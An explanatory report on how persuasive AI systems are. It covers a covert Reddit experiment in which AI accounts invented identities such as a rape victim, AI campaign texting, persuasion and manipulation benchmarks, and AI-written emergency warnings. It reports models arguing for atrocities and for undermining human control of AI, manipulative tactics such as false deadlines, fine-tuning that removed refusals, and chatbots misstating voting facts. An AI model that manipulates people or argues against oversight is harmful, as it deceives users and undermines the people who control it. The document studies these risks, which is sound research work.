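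404 Media reported that the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed some personal identity or experience, and three-quarters appealed to outside sources. The released data don't include which version wrote each comment, so it's impossible to tell from them whether the false identities earned more deltas than the arguments did.

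The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users and moderators objected to the hidden use of AI, the invented identities and the profiling of people without their consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts used in it. Reddit also threatened to sue, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the study and withdrew its preprint.

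Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since someone using AI to manipulate people won't ask for consent or tell the truth. The audience was less realistic than the deceit, because few places online are full of people asking strangers to change their minds.

### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

In 2026, some political campaigns used language models to reach voters by text message, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). A campaign gives the model approved material and instructions, and the model can then hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. One candidate who used this approach was Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

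*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies that sell this service, advises campaigns to open with a short introduction and a question. The company worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026.

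Most people don't reply when a campaign's AI chatbot texts them. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, an outside group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group said that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9% (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026). Tadepalli, citing CBS News, gives a response rate of 1.7% for another campaign and adds that only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

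Companies that sell the service tend to quote higher rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. The response rate and the conversation count could both be right if each voter got several texts. In a campaign focused on Washington, nearly 71,000 texts produced a 2% response rate and 115 donations, according to company figures in TelcoNews.

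None of these figures measures persuasion. A reply can be a question, an insult or a request to stop, and the people who reply may already support the candidate. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that ordinary texts, with no AI conversation, can increase turnout slightly. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, notes that voters receive so many political texts that they have begun to tune them out.

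Campaigns in California and North Dakota have to tell people in the first message that they are texting with an AI. This might reduce replies further, but the startup in the Campaigns & Elections article says it sometimes increases them, and that some people ask more questions when they know. This is an anecdote from a company with a product to sell, but it is plausible for voters who would feel awkward questioning a volunteer.

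### From 100,000 texts to people moved

A rough calculation shows how much these rates matter, but it also needs an estimate of how much a chat changes a voter's views. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a short chat immediately raised support for lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally by about 13 percentage points. The effect fell to 5 points about a month later. The middle case below uses the 5-point effect, the 1.7% response rate and the midpoint of the 10–20% engagement range. The low case uses Wisconsin's response rate. The high case combines the top of Santalucia's ranges with the immediate 21-point effect from the overt chat about basic income.

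| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who reply | 0.9% | 1.7% | 10% |
| People who reply | 900 | 1,700 | 10,000 |
| Share of those who stay engaged | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| People in a real conversation | 90 | 255 | 2,000 |
| Effect per conversation (pp) | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Net people moved | 4 or 5 | 13 | 420 |

All three results depend on assumptions that nobody has tested:

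- Each voter gets one text, it arrives, and the response rates apply to voters instead of messages.
- An hour of intermittent texting, or ten texts, works as well as a paid chat in a survey.
- People who choose to reply are as open to persuasion as paid participants. Committed supporters would have no room to move, and hostile voters might move less.
- An effect on a policy carries over to choosing a candidate. In the 2024 American election experiment, opinions of Harris and Trump moved by only two to four points on a 100-point scale.
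- The effect lasts until election day. The high case is especially generous here because it uses a rating taken straight after the conversation.
- People who reply briefly, or not at all, don't change their minds.

The last assumption could change the result in either direction. In the middle case, 1,445 people reply and soon drop out. If their exchanges moved them by even one percentage point, the campaign would gain another 14 people and more than double its total. But 98,300 people never reply. If the text annoyed one in every 7,500 of them enough to switch sides, the campaign would lose everything it had gained.

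### The cost of moving a voter

A campaign could accept low response rates if each conversation were cheap enough. Chen and colleagues compared the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot to the cost of doing so with an unskippable YouTube advertisement. For each method, they divided the cost of reaching one person by the average effect on a person reached.

To estimate the chatbot's cost, the researchers ran ads through Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, that is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the figure to $53, and recruiting on Prolific lowered it to $48.

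For the YouTube advertisement, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or $0.05 per view, based on what political practitioners told them about 2024. In their survey experiment, a video also had a lasting effect of about 5 points, but participants had to pay attention. The researchers assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points, which gives a cost of $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per voter persuaded.

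The chatbot's advantage depends almost entirely on the assumption that the advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect, while the chatbot keeps 100%. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the team consulted, whose median was 14%. At that median, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, its cost would rise to roughly $340–$530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, and say that people recruited on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those from Meta. The $48–$74 range is therefore closer to a best case than to what a campaign should expect to pay.

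Campaigns would also need to get enough people to talk to the chatbot. Conversations with all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would yield about 5,500 extra votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid offer and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Extrapolating that rate to 130 million adults would give 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes. The researchers think this is probably an upper bound, partly because people may trust an advertisement from a university more than one from a campaign.

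### AI-made advertisements and election results

Advertisements solve the reach problem by interrupting people, and campaigns seem to have spent much more on AI-made ads than on chatbots. Tadepalli cites a total of at least $187 million for the 2026 midterms. Deseret News (2026) describes several of these ads from the Texas Senate race. In January, Ken Paxton's campaign released a 40-second AI-generated video, with a small disclosure, of Senator John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Cornyn replied in March with an AI-generated video of Paxton driving with his alleged mistresses. That video had no disclosure.

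In these cases AI makes the film, but viewers can't ask questions or get answers to their own objections. The results on AI conversations are therefore weak evidence of how well such advertisements work. AI may make them cheaper or more outrageous without making them more convincing.

Tadepalli argues that the election result is evidence against AI's ability to persuade voters. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-made advertisements, yet Republicans lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

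This is reasonable evidence against a huge effect, but it can't isolate a small or moderate one. A party may spend more because it is losing. The economy, the candidates and the president's popularity also affect the result, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls can miss by several points because they reach the wrong mix of voters. The last polls would also already reflect any earlier changes of mind. The same reasoning would make AI look powerful in Wisconsin, where Taylor won easily after the texting campaign.

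A campaign could learn more by randomly leaving some voters off its texting list. It could then use public records to check whether the texts raised turnout, and surveys to ask about the choice of candidate. Small effects would still be hard to detect. With 100,000 people texted, 100,000 left alone and every vote known, the standard error would be about 0.22 percentage points. In the texting example, the effect is 0.013 points in the middle case, about a seventeenth of the standard error, and 0.42 points in the high case, just under two standard errors.

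### Foreign influence operations

Foreign governments have used language models to write posts and comments under false names. Since 2024 OpenAI has reported on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The Breakout Scale rates such operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond their own accounts, and Tadepalli notes that none of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

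These operations mostly failed because they didn't reach an audience, and more fluent posts don't help an account that nobody follows. However, that report covers 2024 models and includes only operations the developer caught. Operations that ran a downloadable model on their own computers, or that blended in successfully, would be missing. The scale also measures spread rather than changed opinions, so a high score wouldn't prove that an operation had persuaded anyone.

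Tadepalli also points to hundreds of fake accounts that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found arguing against limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China. He doubts that they changed any minds, which is a fair guess about anonymous one-line posts but is not based on a measurement.

### Whether attention is the bottleneck

Simon thinks it is hard to get people's attention and harder still to change an established view. Tadepalli argues that persuasion is easier in experiments than in ordinary life, because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. The texting figures and the stealth experiment support both writers on attention. But the stealth experiment also shows that reach isn't the only problem, because people who did hear the covert argument changed their views much less than those in the overt chat.

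Linch reaches a similar conclusion because AI persuasion seems to be lacking in the world, and gives that impression more weight than laboratory results in which AI outperformed human experts. The impression could be wrong in either direction. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, and the failures that researchers and journalists find are the ones clumsy enough to notice.

The main objection to the bottleneck argument is that many people now ask chatbots for political advice without any campaign having to reach them. In a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). That is almost nine times the 1.7% who answered one campaign's texts. But the survey recruited people through online advertisements and text messages, so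 it may have over-represented those comfortable with such tools, and some respondents may not follow through on their plans.

Chatbots sometimes answer these voters with a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots also get voting facts wrong. Matt Lusty, a Utah consultant, told Deseret News that in 2024 ChatGPT recommended a candidate to him based on a Donald Trump endorsement that didn't exist. Such errors can matter even when nobody has instructed the model to persuade.

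NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes advice for campaigns to publish clearer pages on specific issues, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and often cite YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that follows this advice can influence a chatbot's answers without starting the conversation itself.

Usage records suggest that conversations about elections are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Many voters could still have asked about the election once. If every user had 200 conversations before an election and asked about it in one of them, the share would be 0.5%. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot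 are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade.

Weak campaigns also don't show how well a strong one could do. Convos had been operating for little more than a year by the midterms, and the stealth experiment used a cautious prompt on models with no special training in persuasion. A company that trained a model to persuade, or tilted its answers on many subjects at once, might have more effect. Velez and colleagues accept this but think a stronger effort would be easier to detect, both for users and for outsiders who regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and compare its answers.

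Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them over long periods. The stealth experiment offers little support for that so far. In its weekly surveys, the effect did not grow over the eight weeks. People who trusted the assistant shifted their views somewhat more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, participants had used the assistant for only a month when the covert arguments began.

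## Developers' tests of persuasion and the safety rules that use them

Developers may want to know how persuasive a model is before they release it, but experiments with thousands of paid volunteers are slow and expensive. Some experiments would also be unethical, such as those that expose volunteers to persuasive arguments for terrorism. AI companies and outside researchers therefore use quicker tests, in which paid raters or other models stand in for the people being persuaded.

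### Tests without a full human trial

One OpenAI test uses the style of argument found on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where the Zurich team ran its secret experiment. As Linch describes it, the test works roughly like this:

1. A model writes an argument meant to change someone's mind, like the replies on the forum.
2. Contractors rate the quality of the argument.
3. The researchers compare its rating with those of arguments that people wrote, which gives the model a percentile.

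GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile, meaning that its arguments typically rated above 78% of the human ones.

The contractors judge whether an argument looks persuasive, and they may never have held the opinion it attacks, so the test doesn't measure whether anyone changes their mind. The percentile only ranks the model's arguments against human replies on the forum. Most of those replies change nobody's mind, so a model could outrank most of them and still convince hardly anyone. Once a model's arguments beat nearly all the human ones, the test can barely detect further improvement in later models.

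On the live forum, GPT-4o's accounts ranked around the 98th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. That may be right, but the two scores don't measure the same thing, because the Zurich system posted only its best replies and often invented a personal history.

Other tests use only AI models. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other to say a particular word. Developers can run these conversations in large numbers at no risk to anyone. But the results apply to people only if the listening model gives in when a person would. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) note in *It's the Thought that Counts* that many researchers dispute that it does.

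A model can also grade how persuasive a text is. Kowal and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o to argue with varying intensity and then having GPT-4o rate the results. It was right 86% of the time when it only had to decide whether a message was trying to persuade. On a 100-level scale, it was right about 2% of the time, little better than guessing, and it often chose numbers such as 85 whatever the true level.

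### Whether models will argue for harmful positions

A very persuasive model does little direct harm if it refuses to argue for violence, while a mediocre one that agrees could reach a great many people. Kowal and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore built a benchmark of willingness, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. They wrote 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to incitement to serious crimes. A test runs as follows:

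1. The researchers give a model one statement and instruct it to persuade a user that the statement is right.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts with a belief of 0 to 20 out of 100 and objects.
3. The two exchange three rounds of messages.
4. One model flags refusals, and GPT-4o labels each message as an attempt to persuade or not.
5. The main score is the share of first replies that attempt persuasion.

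Every model tried to persuade on the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried on 59 of the 100 statements in the most harmful category, which covered physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual abuse of children and torture. It refused all 100 times when the researchers asked it to help commit the same acts, so its safety training had apparently covered helping with these crimes but not persuading others to commit them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost every time on these topics.

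In February 2026 the team tested newer models (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*).

| Company | Attempts on the most harmful topics, 2025 test | Attempts on the most harmful topics, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 30–35% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90% |

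The figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from its low reasoning setting, in which the model reasons less before it answers. On the high setting, the rate fell to about 25%. The prompt also affected the rate somewhat. It described the exercise as research and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade 75% of the time. Rates had also risen and fallen sharply between earlier Gemini releases, so a good score for one version is weak evidence about the next.

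GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were much less strict about conspiracy theories and arguments for undermining human control of AI, refusing only 15–20% of the time. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. OpenAI may have tightened its training before GPT-5.2, but those experiments also used different prompts and theories.

The scores are accurate enough to separate models that usually refuse from models that usually comply, but not to rank models a few points apart. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages that excluded obvious refusals. As the judge, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority label on 84% of the sample overall and 77% on the most harmful topics. When the team tried other models as the judge and the simulated user, the measured rate at which GPT-4o attempted persuasion on those topics ranged from 56% to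 74%.

This benchmark scores weak and strong arguments the same. Kowal and colleagues defend this by arguing that testing whether the messages persuade people would be unethical here, and that even a low success rate could do great harm if someone sent the messages widely. Their test also gives the model an explicit instruction, so it wouldn't detect a model that slowly gains a user's trust for its own purposes.

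### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Akbulut and colleagues measured persuasive ability instead, using less dangerous topics and human participants. Their nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and that was told not to deceive. The third read one-sided information cards. The conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

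In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

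The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who had started out against the position the model or cards promoted.

| Subject | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make the effect sound larger than the percentages do. In finance, 327 people switched after talking to the manipulative model and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 3.44 (95% interval 2.63 to 4.51). People who talked to the model were less than twice as likely to switch (65% against 35%), not 3.4 times as likely.

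The effects on behaviour were smaller. In the finance experiments, 62% of people given the manipulative model staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the policy experiments, 40% agreed to sign the petition, compared with 34%. The model did not detectably increase donations or the number of people who paid for a supplement trial.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary by King (2026), says the AI was least effective on health. Much of the difference between topics may come from the cards the AI was compared with, as Akbulut and colleagues partly acknowledge. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and they worked unusually well. Among people who already leaned the promoted way, 58% of those who read the health cards moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, compared with 17% of those who read the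 finance cards. With the manipulative model, the figures were 59% for health and 49% for finance. People's health choices were therefore not especially hard to shift, but the model was compared with more persuasive cards on that topic.

When instructed to manipulate people in the policy experiments, the model used at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline, in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The instruction didn't make it significantly better at changing people's minds on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with slightly less change, while blaming outsiders and casting doubt on other sources correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, and the cue counts are approximate because the model that labelled the cues was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on deliberately difficult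 ones.

Responses in India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves on health and policy, though their existing opinions hardened less. Because the comparisons include people who only read cards, they show that populations respond differently to the whole exercise. They don't establish whether AI has a different effect in India, but they are still a reason not to apply British or American results to the rest of the world.

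King adds that the studies did not test safeguards on topics such as terrorism and child safety, which Google tests separately. The studies' results therefore don't conflict with Kowal and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Pro would argue for almost anything.

### Company frameworks and European rules

Several AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take if a model reaches them. In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion.

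The new version requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also pointed to its existing ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and to the safeguards behind it, in an explanation quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

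OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the reasons concerned hacking. One unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and a forthcoming model, Astra, had come close to the critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra in *Path to Astra*.

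By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to extra harm on a severe scale. The framework gives no number for "substantially", so none of the percentages above can show on its own whether a model has reached the threshold.

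If a model did reach the threshold, Google would have to make a documented case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. Google would also protect the model from theft, but only with moderate security. According to the framework, manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can develop defences, so the benefits of stricter security wouldn't justify hindering innovation.

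Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among four areas of severe risk. Google found that the model made more attempts to manipulate than its predecessors but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the average odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the test had too few participants to establish a difference. They think the newer model is probably more effective. The data are consistent with that, but also with no change. A test this imprecise can't provide much reassurance, and a threshold that relies on it could miss a real increase in effectiveness.

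Others also list manipulation as a risk. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of critical risk. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most advanced models should assess, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A company that signs the code therefore has to consider manipulation even if its own framework omits it.

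The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, bans systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its outcome. Such a definition is hard to apply in tests before release, because no outcome exists yet and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it.

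### Whether persuasion needs a threshold

OpenAI's decision is easier to defend by the company's own criteria than critics suggest. Persuasion is hard to measure, and its effects are neither immediate nor clearly irreversible. Most of a single conversation's effect on opinions fades within months, and few voters reply to a campaign's chatbot. The ability to persuade also helps people give up false conspiracy theories, so a developer can't simply remove it.

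The blogger thezvi rejects the principle behind such criteria, arguing that a company shouldn't prepare only for dangers it can describe in detail. Severity also depends on how many people a model reaches. If a popular chatbot's slanted advice cost two million users $50 each, the total loss would be $100 million, although no single user would have suffered severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point about small harms adding up. A ban on manipulating political views would not cover this case, which resembles the finance experiments, where the model did best compared with the cards.

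However, a threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. Google had one when it released Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for nearly every atrocity in the benchmark on its low setting. OpenAI had dropped its threshold, yet GPT-5.1 almost never argued for them. Refusal seems to depend more on whether a company trains and tests for it directly, and the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that companies can achieve it.

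Retraining can also remove a model's refusals. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's customisation service to retrain GPT-4o on data that the company's filters did not catch. Its attempt rates rose to between 93% and 100% on all five of the most harmful topics. Once someone has removed the refusals, the remaining risk depends on how persuasive the model is and how many people it can reach, which is the best reason to keep measuring persuasive ability as well.

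## Public emergencies: tests of AI-written warnings and the record of chatbots

Academic researchers have done most of the work on whether a model can warn a town about a flood, which developers' persuasion tests don't measure. These researchers mainly test small models that an emergency agency could run on its own computers. Such models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a leading model would perform. The kinds of mistake they make are more informative, because many are hard to notice in a message that reads well.

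### Training a model to write warnings

Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025), in *CrisiText*, built a large collection of warnings that follow an emergency as it unfolds. They made it in four steps:

1. They collected descriptions of emergencies from two archives, FEMA's store of past American alerts and the Global Terrorism Database.
2. GPT-4o-mini turned each description into a chain of up to 15 events in order. A flood might begin with a river passing its flood level, followed by a closed road and then a second front bringing more rain.
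3. The same model wrote a warning of at most 300 characters for each event. Its prompt included expert advice on tone and FEMA's public instructions for that hazard.
4. It also wrote three deliberately bad versions of each warning: one with a poor tone, one with poor advice and one with both.

The result covers 17,771 emergencies of 13 types, from avalanches to armed attacks, and contains more than 400,000 messages. In one example, weeks of rain had soaked the ground in western Washington. The good message told people to move indoors during heavy rain and avoid driving unless they had to. One of the bad messages suggested soaking up the water around the house with towels.

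Two crisis communication experts checked 1,000 of the good messages. They found wrong advice in five and made small edits to 38 more, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". At that rate, about 500 of the 104,000 good messages would contain wrong advice, which a model trained on the messages could learn.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Hackenburg and colleagues had made more persuasive, which is small enough to run on a laptop. They trained one version to imitate the good messages and another with a method called ORPO, which also trains the model to avoid the bad ones. For comparison, they gave a copy without this training the guidelines and a few examples in its prompt.

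The main scores measured how closely each new message matched the good message for the same event. One of them, ROUGE-1, measures how many words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 0.31, ORPO 0.39 and imitation 0.44. Imitation reached 0.45 when the model was also given FEMA's instructions and the earlier warnings about the same emergency. When a larger model judged the messages, neither ORPO nor imitation did clearly better.

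Counting shared words is a weak way to measure whether a warning is safe. If the reference message is "Move to high ground now," then "Do not move to high ground now" contains all five words and scores 0.83, while "Climb to a higher place immediately" shares only "to" and scores 0.18.

Gonella and colleagues therefore also read and compared the messages. Without guidelines or examples, the untrained model wrote short, incomplete warnings in alarming language. Guidelines made the advice fuller, but the messages averaged 391 characters, well over the limit. Examples improved the length and tone, but the model often warned about an earlier event in the chain instead of the latest one. In a real flood, it could warn people about a closed road after a dam had failed. The researchers considered only the trained versions reliable.

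However, some of the reference messages have serious faults. In one scenario, a hurricane threatens three named towns with six to nine feet of flooding. The reference message doesn't name the towns, the sender or the time, and it suggests sheltering in "an interior room or storm cellar". This is sensible in high winds but dangerous in a storm surge, because cellars flood. A model that reproduced this message exactly would get a perfect score.

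One of the prompts told the model to avoid words such as "dangerous" and "extreme". This may prevent panic, but it could also lead to warnings that understate an extreme hazard.

The researchers also tested whether the training carried over to a new kind of emergency by training a model on two of three hazards (attacks, tornadoes and winter weather) and testing it on the third. The model described the unfamiliar hazard about equally well with or without FEMA's instructions, but it gave better advice with them. The judge preferred the version with instructions for 74% of attacks, 71% of winter weather events and 63% of tornadoes. An agency that faces a new hazard or has its own local rules should therefore give the model the official advice rather than rely on its training.

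### Warnings in several languages

An agency that serves people who speak different languages can write a warning once and translate it, or have a model write it directly in each language. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) tested the second approach. Native speakers translated the 1,000 expert-checked English warnings into Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian, and changed the emergency number from 911 to 112. The researchers then trained one Llama model on most of the warnings, in all five languages.

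One native speaker of each language then chose the best of three versions of each warning for 50 events. The versions differed in temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. All five readers most often chose the version written at the lowest temperature, which suggests that predictable wording suits warnings.

Quality varied between languages. When the prompt included official instructions, the Bulgarian reader rejected all three versions for 13 of the 50 events because of errors in the text. The automatic scores did not reflect this. At the lowest temperature, BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording, was 0.911 with the instructions and 0.912 without them. With only one reader per language, it's hard to tell whether the Bulgarian was bad or the reader was strict, but comments on the Bulgarian and German messages mention objective faults, including grammatical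 errors and unfinished text.

Four of the five readers preferred the model without the instructions, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that instructions improve advice. The researchers suggest that training had already taught this model what to recommend, so the instructions mainly made the prompt longer. In the earlier experiment, the model had not been trained on the hazard.

The other approach depends on good translation. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested four freely available models on texts about COVID-19 in 30 languages. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with spBLEU, which compares fragments of words with those in a human translation. They treat a score below 20 as a sign of substantial information loss and a score above 50 as good enough for messages to the public.

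| Language | Best score translating from English | Best score translating into English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 37.2 | 44.6 |
| Ganda | 22.5 | 39.0 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 20.8 | 36.3 |
| Tigrinya | 16.8 | 32.9 |

Three of the four models did much worse than the best one, scoring below 8 when translating into Ganda, which is spoken in Uganda, and below 5 for Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The difference between the two directions matters in a disaster because an aid agency might get the gist of a plea for help in Tigrinya but be unable to send safe instructions back.

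Some of the other scores are hard to believe. NLLB-200, a Meta model built for translation, scored 5.6 for Latin American Spanish but 45.0 for Nigerian Fulfulde, a language with far less text to learn from. A mix-up of files or language settings could produce this pattern, so the exact ranking of languages is doubtful. The failures in Ganda and Tigrinya are more credible because they also appear in Aya-101's results, and that model did well on Spanish and Portuguese. French also falls short of the standard for public messages, which suggests that the standard is strict or that these models are too weak to translate such messages in almost any language.

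A translation can also keep the facts but lose the urgency. Ticona and Anastasopoulos had ChatGPT write short disaster scenarios, selected 100 and machine-translated them into 29 languages. Llama 3.2 then rated each one on a six-step scale from "not urgent" to "critical". The model rated a major gas leak in a residential area critical in English and Indonesian, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic.

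Eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, labelled the urgency of the same scenarios in English and their own language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude that people judge urgency consistently across languages, although two-thirds of the scenarios that the students rated "very low" in English became "low" in translation.

The model's inconsistency across languages is partly due to its size. This version of Llama has one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and its English labels were odd too. It rated winds that could cause minor damage as high and rapidly rising rivers as medium. No Amharic or Marathi speaker checked the translations, so they may have lost the urgency of the gas leak. The Spanish labels are stronger evidence of inconsistency, because Spanish speakers did take part. Llama rated a tornado in a city centre as critical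 in English and low in Spanish. An emergency service that sorted incoming messages with this model could leave Spanish speakers waiting longest.

### Trust and obedience

People may ignore even a well-written warning if they distrust its author. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) suggests that AI's wording need not cause distrust. In a February 2025 test in Austin, University of Texas researchers ran AI-written and human-written advertisements about emergency preparedness on Facebook. People often found the AI-written ones more credible. The AI-written ones also caused more concern, while the human-written ones made people feel safer.

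Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, argues that concern is more useful because people who feel safe may not prepare. Her argument is reasonable, but the team tracked clicks, comments and likes, which don't show whether anyone prepared for a freeze. The study also compared two texts by different writers, so it can't show how people would react to the same alert if they learned AI had written it.

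The planned experiment in *To run or not to run* addresses that question more directly. It will show 420 people a social media post about an approaching hurricane, with an evacuation order and a shelter. The post will come from either an AI or a human, with or without a mistake. This design can distinguish general distrust of machines from a lower tolerance for their mistakes.

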